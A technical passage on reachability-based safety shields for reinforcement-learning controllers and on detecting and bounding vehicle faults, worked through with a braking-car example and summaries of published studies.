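A safe set classifies states, but a learned policy outputs actions, so the shield must determine which actions keep the vehicle in the set. The usual test predicts which states the vehicle could reach by the next control step if it took an action, and accepts the action only if all of those states are in the safe set. The shield can apply this test by removing unsafe actions before the policy chooses (masking), replacing a rejected action with the backup controller's (replacement), moving a rejected action to the nearest safe one (projection), or limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink (a control barrier condition).

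### One control step of the braking car

Suppose the braking car can now also accelerate, at up to 2 m/s². It is travelling at 20 m/s and is 27.4 m from the obstacle. It can brake at 8 m/s², and its shield acts every 0.1 s. It needs 25 m to stop, so its margin *V* is 2.4 m.

The policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². In 0.1 s the car would cover 2.01 m and reach 20.2 m/s. That leaves a gap of 25.39 m, but from 20.2 m/s the car needs 20.2²/16 = 25.50 m to stop, so the shield rejects the action. Coasting would leave 25.40 m with 25 m needed, so it passes. For any acceleration *u* (negative for braking), the margin after the step is

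*V*⁺(*u*) = 25.4 − 0.005*u* − (20 + 0.1*u*)²/16,

which reaches zero at about *u* = 1.56 m/s². Every action from −8 to 1.56 m/s² is therefore safe.

Masking restricts the policy to this range. If the car had only four commands, −8, −4, 0 and +2, the mask would remove +2. Masking is difficult with several continuous controls. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that the safe actions can then form a complicated non-convex set, and that a poorly designed mask can disturb the learning algorithm.

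Replacement applies the backup controller's full braking, which preserves the whole 2.4 m margin but changes the command by 10 m/s². If the policy keeps proposing +2, the shield brakes fully for two steps and then accepts the third proposal, because accelerating at 18.4 m/s would still leave 9 cm of margin. After that it brakes until the car has almost stopped. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) warn that shields which wait until the last moment can make a robot oscillate like this at the edge of the safe set, or leave it stuck there. They also note that replacement is often the easiest design to implement, and that it performed best in a 2023 benchmark by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues.

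Projection applies 1.56 m/s², a correction of 0.44 m/s², but this uses up the whole margin, so the only safe action on the next step is full braking. Projection minimises the correction at each step, but a small correction now can force a very large one 0.1 s later.

A barrier condition prevents this by limiting the share of the margin that the car may lose in one step:

*V*⁺ ≥ (1 − η)*V*, with η between 0 and 1.

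With η = 1, this condition is the plain safety test. With η = 0.25, the car must keep 1.8 m of its 2.4 m margin, so it must brake at 5.57 m/s² or harder. A shield with this condition would also have acted sooner. Coasting at 20 m/s reduces the margin by 2 m per step, which violates the condition once the margin is below 8 m. The car would start braking gently at a gap of 33 m, then progressively harder.

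| Design | Acceleration applied (m/s²) | Margin 0.1 s later (m) |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | +2 | −0.11 |
| Masking | the policy's choice from −8 to +1.56 | between 2.4 and 0 |
| Replacement | −8 | 2.4 |
| Projection | +1.56 | 0 |
| Barrier condition, η = 0.25 | −5.57 | 1.8 |

Many barrier shields use a hand-designed function instead of the reachability value function. Kochdumper and colleagues note that a suitable function is often hard to find, usually excludes many safe states, and may ignore actuator limits. For example, a designer might require the gap to stay above one second of travel. At 20 m/s with a gap of 20 m, following that rule would require braking at 20 m/s², which the car cannot do. The value function avoids this problem because full braking never reduces *V*, so at least one available action always satisfies the condition.

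### Solving the projection, and what to do without a solution

In general, projection solves

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_π‖² over all *u* in *U*,
subject to *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*, *w*)) ≥ 0 for every *w* in *W*,

where *u*_π is the policy's action, *U* contains the actions the actuators can produce, and *W* contains the modelled disturbances. For a barrier condition, (1 − η)*V*(*x*) takes the place of the zero.

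If the safe set is exact for this control step and the vehicle is inside it, the problem always has a solution, because the backup controller's action satisfies the constraint. Outside the set, it may have none. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s with 24.9 m available cannot stop in time, because it needs 25 m even under full braking. If a fault halves the braking force, the car needs 50 m, so no action at 27.4 m is acceptable under the updated model. The problem can also lack a solution because the shield's approximations are too conservative to verify any action as safe, and a solver can run out of time before it finds a solution.

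If the vehicle still has a valid stored plan, it can use that, as in the previous section. Otherwise, the designer can add a slack variable *s*, relax the constraint to *V* ≥ −*s* and penalise *s* heavily. The solver then returns the least bad action, which may reduce the harm but does not guarantee safety.

Obstacles make the projection hard, because a vehicle can often pass on either side and averaging two safe actions may cause a crash. *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) handles this by sampling. The agent chooses the parameters of a short plan, such as a target speed, and every plan ends in a stop. If the reachable set of the chosen plan touches an obstacle, RTS samples other plans and takes the safe one closest to the agent's choice. If it finds none, the robot continues its previous plan. The safety guarantee depends on a bound on how far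 the robot strays from its plan. Shao and colleagues estimate this bound by simulating extreme cases, but they show only for a simple actuator model that these are the worst cases.

Kochdumper and colleagues solve the projection by mixed-integer optimisation. For each obstacle, binary variables select which flat side the reachable set must lie beyond, and continuous variables set the action. This finds the smallest correction, but the worst-case computing time grows very quickly with the size of the problem. The solver took 0.043 s on average in traffic simulations and 0.14 s on the computer of a small racing car. The car in the example would travel 2.8 m in 0.14 s. The shield can allow for this delay by predicting every state the vehicle could reach during the computation and planning from that set.

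Kochdumper and colleagues compared the two methods by flying the trained drone agent from RTS through 100 simulated tunnels under each shield. Both shields intervened at 5,078 of 5,760 steps. The average correction was 1.13 m/s with optimisation and 1.22 m/s with sampling. The gain from optimisation is modest, although sampling should do worse as the number of controls grows.

Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, use gradients instead. They compute how the overlap between a reachable set and an obstacle depends on the action, adjust the action until the two no longer overlap, and check the final plan again. If this fails, the robot executes a fail-safe maneuver. The method needs no vehicle model, because it builds the reachable sets from 500 recorded time steps of random commands, about 50 s of driving or flying. It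 also needs a bound on how sharply the dynamics can vary, which it estimates from the same data.

In their simulations, a quadrotor reached its goal in 76% of runs, compared with 66% under RTS, and neither method had a collision. Computation averaged 60 ms per step, against 261 ms for RTS. The unshielded agent reached the goal in 54% of runs and collided in 59%. These rates cannot describe the same set of episodes, because they total 113% and an episode ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal or collides.

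A test with a six-rotor drone in steady wind is more relevant to damaged vehicles. The drone again had no collisions with the data-driven shield, but it collided in 2% of runs with RTS. The wind probably pushed the drone beyond the tracking error that RTS allowed for, whereas the data-driven shield used data that Selim and colleagues had recorded in wind. A fault can invalidate either kind of shield, by pushing the tracking error beyond what RTS allows for or by leaving the data-driven shield with data that describe a healthy vehicle.

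### Late activation between samples

The shield in the example tests the state that an action would lead to. A simpler shield tests only the present state and brakes when *V* reaches zero. At 27.4 m the margin is still positive, so this shield lets the car accelerate. By the next check the margin is −0.11 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 1.3 m/s even though it then brakes fully. Borquez corrects this sampling problem by making the shield act earlier. Because the car can now accelerate, at 20 m/s the shield has to brake at about 27.5 m instead of 27 m.

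Barrier conditions derived in continuous time have the same weakness. They require the margin to fall no faster than α*V*. With α = 11 per second and a 2.4 m margin, the permitted rate is 26.4 m/s. Accelerating at 2 m/s² reduces the margin at 25 m/s, so the action passes, but 0.1 s later the margin is negative. The discrete condition avoids this because it tests the margin at the end of the step.

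Even a test of the next state can miss a collision on the way there, as with the thin wall in the previous section. Selim and colleagues guarantee safety only at discrete time steps and leave continuous time to future work. Their quadrotor reached 7.9 m/s with ten steps per second, so it could move up to 0.79 m between checked positions. A designer could account for this distance by enlarging the obstacles in the check.

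*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* accounts for the motion between shield steps by checking whole time intervals. It approximates the motion between two steps by a straight line and widens that line by the largest possible error. For a maximum acceleration *a* and a step Δ*t*, the error is at most *a*Δ*t*²/8. At 8 m/s², this is 1 cm for a step of 0.1 s and 1 m for a step of 1 s, so frequent checks add very little extra safety margin.

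### What the agent learns under a shield

During training, the vehicle may carry out a different action from the one the policy proposed. A training record normally contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state, so the designer has to decide which of the two actions to store.

Shao and colleagues store the agent's own choice, which in effect makes the shield part of the environment. The value the agent learns for "accelerate at 2 m/s²" is then the return from proposing that action under this shield. Storing the proposed action suits algorithms that adjust the probabilities of actions drawn from the current policy, since the executed action was not drawn from it. However, the learned values hold only for this shield. If the shield's limits tighten after a fault, the same proposal leads to a different action, and the values become outdated.

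Selim and colleagues store the corrected action. These records show how the vehicle actually responds, so the method can also use them to train a model of the environment. But they don't show what follows from a rejected proposal, so the agent has to extrapolate, and it may overrate the rejected action and keep proposing it. To discourage this, the method penalizes the agent for unsafe choices. If the penalty goes into the same record, however, it counts against the safe action the vehicle carried out. To avoid this, the method can store two records, one for the executed action with its actual reward and one for the proposed action with the penalty.

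Without any penalty, a policy can come to depend on the shield. In the example, projection turns proposals of 1.6, 1.8 and 2 m/s² into the same 1.56 m/s². All three lead to the same state and reward, so training does not favor any of them. Training also does little to teach the policy to brake, because the shield does it. In the evaluation by Shao and colleagues, RTS intervened in 3.3% of cases for a simulated car but in 90.6% for a simulated drone in a cluttered tunnel. The drone never crashed and reached the end of the tunnel in 83.4% of runs, but nearly all of its plans came from the shield's search rather than the policy.

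If the shield's model is wrong after a fault, a vehicle with such a policy has no backup. Running the policy in simulation without the shield would measure how much it depends on the shield, but Shao and colleagues do not include this test in their tabulated results.

Penalising interventions reduces the dependence if the penalty is well chosen. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested fixed penalties on a simulated robot that had to reach the right button among moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention did not change how often the shield acted. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent avoided interventions above all else and its performance collapsed. RTS instead makes the reward depend on the size of the correction. In the car example, a proposal of 2 m/s² would then be penalised more than one of 1.6 m/s², which gives the agent a direction in which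 to improve.

The alternative is to train without the shield and add it afterwards. Kochdumper and colleagues did this for their racing car and for simulated traffic. The racing car hit an obstacle when the policy drove alone and reached its goal with the shield on. In 2,000 traffic scenarios, the policy alone collided in 10 and reached the goal in 1,907. With the shield, it had no collisions and reached the goal in 1,925. A policy that is already competent loses little from a shield, but it has to crash while training without one, so this approach is practical mainly in simulation.

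Training under the shield also made learning faster in some tests. Kochdumper and colleagues gave a simulated quadrotor a path that ran partly through a forbidden region. An agent trained with the shield converged after 400,000 steps and never entered the region. With only a penalty for entering the region, an agent needed 2 million steps and still entered it after training. An agent trained without the shield also stayed out once the shield was added, but it flew less smoothly than the one trained with the shield.

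Shao and colleagues found that their shield, RTS, can make the reward easier to design. Without RTS, their drone learned to crash immediately because crashing stopped it from accumulating negative reward. Their unshielded car collided in 40.2% of training episodes and 17.6% of test runs, and it drove slowly to avoid crashing more often. With RTS, the car had no collisions and reached the goal in every test run. When the agent could choose only from a short list of plans, the car reached the goal in 88% of test runs because it sometimes had no safe plan for getting past the obstacles.

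### Intervening before the last moment

The designs so far let the policy act freely until the next step would be unsafe, which can lead to abrupt corrections. Suppose the agent picks an action once per second while the shield checks it every 0.1 s. At a gap of 40 m, the agent chooses to coast. The shield allows this for 0.7 s and then brakes fully. Coasting for the whole second would leave a gap of 20 m, but the car needs 25 m to stop. If the shield had checked the whole second in advance, it could have braked at about 1.7 m/s² for that second and kept the car safe.

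*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds such an advance check. It verifies the agent's entire action followed by a fail-safe maneuver. If the check fails, proactive replacement tries random alternatives until one passes. Proactive projection looks for a collision-free target on the straight line to the intended position. If neither finds an acceptable action, the robot executes a neutral one, such as a zero command. The ordinary shield keeps running as well, so an error in the advance check reduces performance but not safety.

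On four navigation tasks, proactive projection greatly reduced the number of fail-safe interventions but slightly lowered the return. Proactive replacement helped less because random sampling often found no acceptable action. For a simulated six-joint robot arm working near a person, both methods reduced interventions about tenfold, and replacement did so without any loss of performance. The navigation results somewhat overstate the shield's performance because it received the exact positions of all obstacles, while the agent had only simulated distance sensors.

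Jin and colleagues go further by choosing replacement actions according to their long-term return. When the policy's next few actions are not all verifiably safe, their shield copies the agent's table of estimated returns. It then simulates short sequences of moves with the shield active, updates the copy and picks an action from it, leaving the original policy unchanged.

They tested this in small grid worlds where the map changed after training. In one, new obstacles blocked the learned route. A conventional shield that replaced unsafe moves with a stop kept the agent safe but left it stuck permanently. The agent also got stuck with the predictive shield when the shield checked only the next move. When the shield checked one move further, the agent got around the obstacles by a route that was on average only 6% longer than the best one, but each step took more computation. In the other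 grid world, a gate was closed at first and opened at the third step. The conventional shield did best there because waiting happened to be the right choice.

These tests changed only the map, but a vehicle fault creates a similar mismatch between what the policy learned and what is now possible. A predictive shield might therefore keep a damaged vehicle useful until engineers can retrain its policy, though the shield would first need an updated vehicle model. The method also works only on finite grids, and its optimality argument assumes that obstacles do not move.

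### Reachability as a training cost

A designer can also use reachability to train the policy and leave out the shield. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this for a car that has to swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road. Their safety margin covers the distance to the obstacle and the risk of a skid. They train a network on recorded data of extreme driving to estimate whether the car can stay safe over the coming seconds.

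The network's output becomes a cost between 0 and 1. The cost is zero inside the learned safe set and grows with the predicted violation outside it. Training then maximises the expected reward subject to

*J*_c = E[Σ γ_c^t *c*_t] ≤ *d*_c,

where *c*_t is the cost at step *t*, γ_c a discount factor just below 1, and *d*_c the budget. The algorithm subtracts λ(*J*_c − *d*_c) from the objective and raises the weight λ while the average cost is over budget. In simulation and on a real car, Jiang and colleagues report that the policy reached its goal more often than the baselines, swerved more smoothly and kept larger safety margins.

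The cost warns the agent earlier than a collision penalty would, because it rises as soon as a crash or skid becomes hard to avoid. But like any constrained formulation, this one limits only the average cost. The learned boundary has no guarantee either, because its definition assumes the worst disturbance, while the training target uses the next state recorded in the data. The network therefore learns from the disturbances that happened to occur.

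Such errors do less damage in a cost function used for training than in a shield, where a single wrong sign can allow a fatal action. A policy trained this way should also stay further from the boundary, so a hard shield added afterwards would rarely have to intervene.

For a vehicle that may suffer a fault, the larger difference is how quickly a new safe set takes effect. A shield reads its safe set at every control step, so it applies a new one as soon as the set is loaded. In the method of Jiang and colleagues, the safe set influences the car only through the policy's trained weights. If the brakes or steering weaken, a corrected safe set has no effect until the policy is retrained.

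## Describing and detecting the fault

A shield can switch to a new safe set within one control step, but it first needs a model of the damaged vehicle. Engineers choose a mathematical form for the fault. The vehicle then has to detect the fault and bound its size from noisy measurements, preferably before it reaches a state where the damage matters.

### Faults as changes to the model

Near a steady condition such as hover, engineers often approximate a vehicle by a linear model,

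*x*(*k*+1) = *A* *x*(*k*) + *B* *u*(*k*) + *w*(*k*),

where the matrix *A* describes how the state changes by itself and *B* describes the effect of the controls. Daniels, Teutsch and colleagues (2025), in *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults*, represent every fault as a new pair of matrices within known limits.

If an actuator becomes less effective, its column of *B* is multiplied by a factor λ below 1. *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (van Beers, Kim and colleagues, 2026) models a damaged quadrotor propeller by multiplying that rotor's thrust coefficient by λ. A stuck actuator applies a constant force whatever the command, so a constant term replaces its column of *B*. Extra mass weakens the effect of every force, and aerodynamic damage, such as ice on a wing, changes the entries that describe lift, drag and damping.

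An actuator can also act without a command. In 2021, a software failure fired the thrusters of the Nauka module after it had docked with the International Space Station, and the station lost control of its attitude for 45 minutes. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) models such faults in continuous time as *x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu* + *Cw*, where *u* contains the inputs from the working actuators and *w* contains those from the faulty ones, which may take any value within their full range. Most earlier work on fault-tolerant control covers only weakened or locked actuators.

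For the braking car at 20 m/s, these faults have the following effects:

| Fault | Deceleration at command *u* (m/s²) | Guaranteed maximum (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *u* | 8 | 25 |
| Brakes at half effectiveness | 0.5*u* | 4 | 50 |
| Brakes stuck at 3 m/s² | 3 | 3 | 67 |
| Motor pushes forward by up to 2 m/s² | *u* − *w*, with *w* from 0 to 2 | 6 | 33 |
| Mass 30% higher | *u*/1.3 | 6.2 | 32.5 |

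*Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (Wafi, 2026) instead adds an actuator fault to the model as an unknown input *f*, and a sensor fault as an unknown offset in the measurement. An additive term can represent any actuator fault, but its value may change with the command. If the brakes keep half their effect, *f* is 1 m/s² for a gentle braking command of 2 m/s², and 4 m/s² for a full braking command of 8 m/s². A shield that used the first value for an emergency stop would predict 7 m/s² of braking, when the car would brake at only 4 m/s².

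### Which losses a vehicle can survive

Some faults leave too little control authority for any controller to compensate. Bouvier and Ornik test for this in linear systems by calculating how much control remains after the working actuators cancel the worst unwanted input, a remainder they call *Z*. In the car with the faulty motor, the brakes may need 2 of their 8 m/s² to cancel the motor, so *Z* contains every net deceleration up to 6 m/s².

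If the faulty actuators can produce an effect that the working ones cannot cancel, *Z* is empty, and no controller can guarantee that the vehicle returns to its steady condition. The vehicle can return from any state if *Z* is not empty, the control in *Z* can influence every state variable, and no eigenvalue of *A* has a positive real part. An eigenvalue with a positive real part makes some deviation grow by itself, and actuators with limited force cannot reverse that deviation once it is large enough.

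Bouvier and Ornik applied the test to ADMIRE, a model of a fighter jet, linearised at Mach 0.3 and 2,000 m. The other actuators could cancel the worst input from any single actuator except the two that deflect the engine's thrust. The jet still fails the eigenvalue condition, but the linear model is valid only near its steady condition, so they computed which nearby states the jet can reach within 0.2 s. In one case, the right outboard elevon (a control surface on the wing) was out of control and the jet was rolling at 0.5 rad/s. The full reachable set, which has nine variables, did not contain steady flight, although a plot of roll angle against roll rate suggested that the jet could return to it in that time.

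A vehicle that passes this test can reach its target but isn't necessarily safe, because its path may cross the failure set. Bouvier and Ornik leave avoiding dangerous states to future work. They also assume that sensors measure the output of every actuator in real time, including the faulty ones.

To measure how much a fault slows a system down, they compare the shortest time to the target before and after the fault, assuming the worst unwanted inputs. Quantitative resilience is the smallest ratio of the two times over all starting states:

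*r*_q = inf over *x*₀ of *T*_healthy(*x*₀) / *T*_damaged(*x*₀).

With half the braking force, the car takes twice as long to stop, a ratio of 0.5. The paper's own example is a building with three rooms, where a worker overrides the automatic door and window in one room. From one set of starting temperatures, the healthy system reaches its target in 42.5 s and the damaged one takes up to 110.5 s, 2.6 times as long.

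Bouvier and Ornik also calculate that the damaged system is at most 6 times slower, whatever the starting temperatures. However, the theorem behind this limit cannot be right as stated, because it would imply that the fault causes no delay for a single room. Its proof supports the smaller of two quantities, but the theorem uses the larger. The limit of 6 may still hold for this building. For small temperature errors, where heat flow through the walls matters little, the healthy system can heat or cool the affected room with 850 W. The damaged one can guarantee 250 W, so it is at most 3.4 times slower.

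### Detecting a fault from impossible measurements

Reachability-based fault detection uses a model of the healthy vehicle to compute the reachable set, which contains every measurement that could come next. *Ellipsotopes* (2021) describes the usual test, which checks whether the measurements lie inside this set. A measurement outside it means the vehicle no longer matches the model.

Suppose again that the car measures its speed to within 0.2 m/s and that its deceleration can differ from the model by up to 0.5 m/s². The car brakes fully when its measured speed is 20 m/s. If nothing has failed, the measured speed half a second later must be between 15.35 and 16.65 m/s, so a measurement of 18 m/s shows that something has failed.

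For a command *u* and remaining effectiveness λ, the healthy and damaged cars can no longer produce the same reading once

*u*(1 − λ)*t* > 0.8 + *t*.

The left side is the difference in speed that the fault causes after *t* seconds, and the right side is the combined uncertainty of the two predictions. With half effectiveness and full braking, detection is certain after 0.27 s. *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (2017) generalises this calculation. It defines an index of how far apart two models are and uses this index to find the shortest record that guarantees detection.

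A car that isn't braking gives the same readings whether or not its brakes work. A shield designed for healthy brakes may not use them until it is too late for the damaged car to stop. Detecting the fault 0.27 s later does not help, because the car is already braking as hard as it can. The car has to test its brakes earlier or measure something else, such as hydraulic pressure. A test at 4 m/s² takes 0.8 s to reveal the fault for certain, and a test at 2 m/s² may never reveal it.

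Daniels and colleagues automate such tests. Their controller keeps a set of all models that fit the data so far. It plans its inputs to follow a reference and to shrink this set, giving more weight to shrinking it while the set is large. The inputs must keep the state within its limits for every model in the set.

In 120 simulated runs of a system with two state variables, a mild fault changed one entry of *A* by 1% for ten steps. The active method detected it in 99.2% of runs, after an average of 3.9 steps. Passive monitoring detected it in 84.2%, after 5.9 steps. A third controller, which adapted its model and had to keep its inputs varied, detected it in 44.2%. A more severe fault could be detected without a deliberate test. Passive monitoring found it in every run, after an average of 1.03 steps, slightly faster than the active method at 1.33.

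### Isolating the fault and bounding its size

An alarm shows only that the healthy model is wrong. A detector can isolate the fault by running the same prediction for each candidate fault model. *Set-based state estimation and fault diagnosis of linear discrete-time descriptor systems* (2020) computes a set of possible outputs for each candidate and, at each measurement, rules out the candidates whose sets do not contain it. *Reachability-based Time-domain Distance Protection* (2026), which deals with faults on power lines, identifies a fault type once the measurements fit its model for a chosen number of periods. *ZETA* (2025) is a MATLAB library with zonotope methods for this kind of estimation and for active diagnosis of linear systems.

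Different faults can produce the same data. If a car normally slows at 8 m/s² under full braking, halving its braking force or doubling its mass would each reduce that to 4 m/s². Pressing the accelerator would distinguish the two faults, since the heavier car would gain speed only half as fast. But a shield that only needs the stopping distance can act before the vehicle has isolated the cause, because that distance is the same for both faults.

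The shield needs bounds on how severe the fault could be. Set-membership estimation provides them by keeping every parameter value that could have produced the data. Suppose the car brakes fully and its speed reading drops from 20 to 18 m/s in half a second. The true drop is between 1.6 and 2.4 m/s, and after allowing for the uncertain deceleration, λ must lie between 0.34 and 0.66. If the reading is 16 m/s after a full second, the interval narrows to 0.39–0.61. More such braking data narrows it further, but not beyond 0.44–0.56, because the deceleration might be off by the full 0.5 m/s² throughout.

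The best guess after half a second is λ = 0.5. With 0.5 m/s² subtracted from the deceleration to allow for the uncertainty, the stopping distance from 18 m/s is about 46 m. At the lower end of the interval for λ, it is about 74 m. A shield that used only the best guess could therefore brake 28 m too late.

The method keeps only the values that fit both old and new data, which is valid only while the parameter stays constant. Daniels and colleagues raise an alarm when the set no longer contains the healthy values or is empty, but they restart from the full range only when it is empty. Otherwise, the remaining interval can be wrong. For example, if earlier data have narrowed λ to 0.95–1 and a fault reduces it to 0.9, new data might allow 0.85–0.97. The overlap, 0.95–0.97, correctly excludes healthy brakes but also excludes the true value. A shield should therefore discard the old interval after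 every alarm.

Gradual faults need a different correction, since there may be no clear moment at which to restart. Wafi models them as *f*(*k*+1) = *f*(*k*) + Δ(*k*), where the change Δ in one step is at most δ. His observer, an algorithm that estimates quantities the sensors do not measure directly, predicts the next measurement and corrects its estimates of the state and the fault in proportion to the error. If disturbances are at most *d*_max, he proves that the combined estimation error *e* satisfies

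‖*e*(*k*)‖ ≤ *M*ρ^*k* ‖*e*(0)‖ + *M*(*d*_max + δ)/(1 − ρ),

with *M* at least 1 and ρ between 0 and 1. The initial error dies out, but an error remains that depends on the disturbances and on how quickly the fault changes. An interval estimator can allow for drift in a similar way, by widening its interval by δ at every step.

Wafi simulated a quadcopter with two oscillating actuator faults and continuous disturbances. He reports that the observer tracked the faults accurately, but he shows this only in plots and gives no numbers for the delay or the error. The proved bound is too loose to give a shield a useful interval here. Taken at face value, the simulation's settings make the bound at least 4, but neither fault exceeds 1.1.

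His controller then subtracts the estimated fault from its commands, which cancels the fault only while the actuators can supply more force. A car that is already braking fully cannot make up for weak brakes, so the shield still needs the smaller safe set.

### False alarms and missed faults

If the noise has no hard limit, a detector needs a threshold that healthy measurements will occasionally cross. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) sets this threshold at *m* standard deviations. Healthy measurements then cause a false alarm 4.6% of the time when *m* = 2 and 0.3% of the time when *m* = 3. The remaining 95.4% and 99.7% are the shares of healthy measurements that pass, although the survey calls them detection probabilities. The probability of detecting a fault depends on the fault's size and falls as *m* rises.

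Even a 0.3% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every 33 seconds for a vehicle that checks ten times a second. The detector could wait for three alarms in a row, which would make false alarms very rare if the errors were independent, but a gust can disturb many measurements in succession. Waiting also delays detection by another 0.2 s, in which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 4 m.

A set-based detector raises no false alarms as long as the noise and disturbances stay within their assumed bounds, but wide bounds hide small faults. In the car example, a loss of up to 12.5% of the braking force may never produce an impossible reading, even under full braking. The shield must therefore always allow for such a loss by assuming a deceleration of 6.5 m/s², which is 87.5% of full braking minus the 0.5 m/s² of uncertainty. At that deceleration, the car needs 30.8 m to stop from 20 m/s, compared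 with 26.7 m without the hidden fault.

Two faults may allow the same states, but some of those states may be much more likely under one fault than the other. Probabilities can therefore distinguish some faults that sets of possible states cannot. *Perron-Frobenius Contractive Operator Matching for Data-Driven Reachable Fault Identification and Recovery* (2026) compares both which states are possible under different faults and how likely they are. A detector that uses these likelihoods needs enough data to tell the faults apart and can still be wrong.

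Van Beers and colleagues look for gradual damage without using a vehicle model. A control system that is close to instability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so successive measurements become more alike. To measure this, they remove the slow trends from a quadrotor's rotor speeds and calculate how strongly each value correlates with the one before.

To test this, they cut pieces off a propeller and flew the quadrotor with thrust losses of 14.6% and 21.5% in one rotor. In hover, the indicator rose clearly for the larger loss but showed no apparent difference between the smaller loss and a healthy rotor. The smaller loss became visible when the quadrotor flew a figure of eight, a path it could still follow. With the larger loss, three of the five figure-of-eight flights crashed, and in the other two the quadrotor repeatedly climbed out of control.

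The indicator cannot be expected to warn of sudden failures, and it gives no fault parameter for updating a shield. It could still prompt a vehicle to test its actuators or fly more gently.

### What the detection delay costs

Complete failures are easier to detect than partial ones but leave less time to react. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate tests for motors and propellers. The motor test compares measured and commanded rotor speeds, and in simulation it detected a stopped motor in 0.028 s. A motor that has lost its propeller keeps turning, so the propeller test compares the thrust expected from the rotor speeds with the quadrotor's actual motion. This took 0.184 s. During takeoff, when there is little height to recover, a simpler test for abnormal acceleration took 0.020 s.

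An existing observer took 0.225 s to diagnose a motor failure and 0.253 s to diagnose a propeller failure. With the new tests, the quadrotor survived 100% of motor failures and 90% of propeller failures in flight, compared with 70% and 60% with the observer. Both systems used the same type of controller, so the faster diagnosis probably explains most of the difference.

Neither system missed a failure or raised a false alarm in these flights, but each group had only 20 flights, and having no false alarms in 20 flights is compatible with a rate of up to 14% per flight. The propeller test responds only when the estimated loss exceeds 80% of a rotor's maximum thrust, so a rotor that has lost half its thrust cannot trigger it. Zhou and colleagues write that combining the tests can also reveal partial losses, though very slight or brief ones may go undetected.

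A shield that prepares for a fault has to include the detection delay in its safe set. If the delay is τ and the damaged car can brake at *a*, the car needs a clear distance of

*d* = *v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*).

Suppose the braking force halves and the car holds 20 m/s for 0.5 s before it reacts. It travels 10 m in that time and another 50 m while braking, so a shield that prepares for this fault permits 20 m/s when 60 m of road is clear. A shield that assumes full braking permits about 31 m/s. The lower limit applies on every trip, even if the car's brakes never fail.

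Faster detection recovers little of the lost speed. With no delay, the limit would rise only to 21.9 m/s, because the damaged car would still need twice the normal braking distance. A delay of 2 s would lower it to 15.3 m/s. Designing the shield for a milder fault allows a higher speed. If at least 80% of the braking force remains, the car can travel at 24.7 m/s with the same half-second delay, but this design gives no safety guarantee for a worse fault.

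## Using safe sets prepared before the fault

Once a detector has bounded the damage, the shield may have less than a second to get a safe set for the damaged vehicle. Engineers can avoid this delay by doing the safe-set computations for many possible faults before the vehicle sets out. They can store one set for the worst fault they expect, a database of sets for chosen faults, or a value function that takes the fault parameter as an input.

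### What each design requires of the braking car

If a fraction λ of the braking force remains, the car's value function is

*V*(*d*, *v*, λ) = *d* − *v*²/(16λ),

so at 20 m/s the car needs 25/λ metres to stop. The table shows the gap that each design requires at this speed when the estimate of λ is correct. The worst-case set assumes that at least half the force remains. The database holds sets for λ = 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the shield uses the nearest entry at or below the estimate.

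| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance the car needs | 25 m | 41.7 m | 62.5 m |
| Gap required by the worst-case set | 50 m | 50 m | 50 m |
| Gap required by the database | 25 m | 50 m | 100 m |
| Gap required with λ as an input | 25 m | 41.7 m | 62.5 m |

The worst-case set is the passive design described earlier, which is too cautious for a healthy car and unsafe when only 40% of the force remains. The database is safe in all three cases but too cautious between its entries. The value function with λ as an input gives the exact distance, so it has no margin if the estimate of λ is wrong.

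Suppose half the braking force remains but the detector estimates 60%. The shield then lets the car wait until it is 41.7 m from the obstacle before braking, but the car needs 50 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s. The database would have prevented this crash because it rounds 0.6 down to 0.5. Rounding down does not always correct an overestimate, however. If the true value were 0.74 and the estimate 0.76, the database would select the 0.75 entry, which is slightly too permissive.

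Errors in estimating λ matter more when the damage is severe. Overestimating λ by 0.01 means underestimating the stopping distance by about 0.25 m when λ is near 1, about 1 m near 0.5 and about 4 m near 0.25. The shield can guard against such errors by using the lower end of the detector's interval for λ, as in the previous section.

Using the lower end is safe for this car because full braking is the best response whatever λ is, and a car with stronger brakes than assumed stops sooner. The safe set for a severe loss of braking therefore lies inside the set for a mild one. Safe sets for faults that change how a vehicle turns or balances are not necessarily nested this way.

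### A database for a damaged business jet

*Database-driven online safe flight envelope prediction and protection* (Zhang, 2019), from Delft University of Technology, presents the most complete database design. Zhang gives two reasons for preparing the safe sets in advance. First, a damaged aircraft cannot manoeuvre freely, so its measurements describe its new dynamics only near the current flight condition, while computing a safe set requires a model that covers all flight conditions. Second, the computation is too slow for an emergency in which a second's delay may be fatal.

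Zhang stores safe flight envelopes, which differ somewhat from the safe sets defined so far. Each envelope is defined from the trim set, the conditions in which the aircraft can fly steadily with its forces and moments in balance. The backward reachable set contains the states from which the aircraft can return to trim within a given time, and the forward reachable set contains the states it can reach from trim within that time. The envelope is the intersection of these two sets, so it contains the states that the aircraft can both reach from trim and return to trim from within that time.

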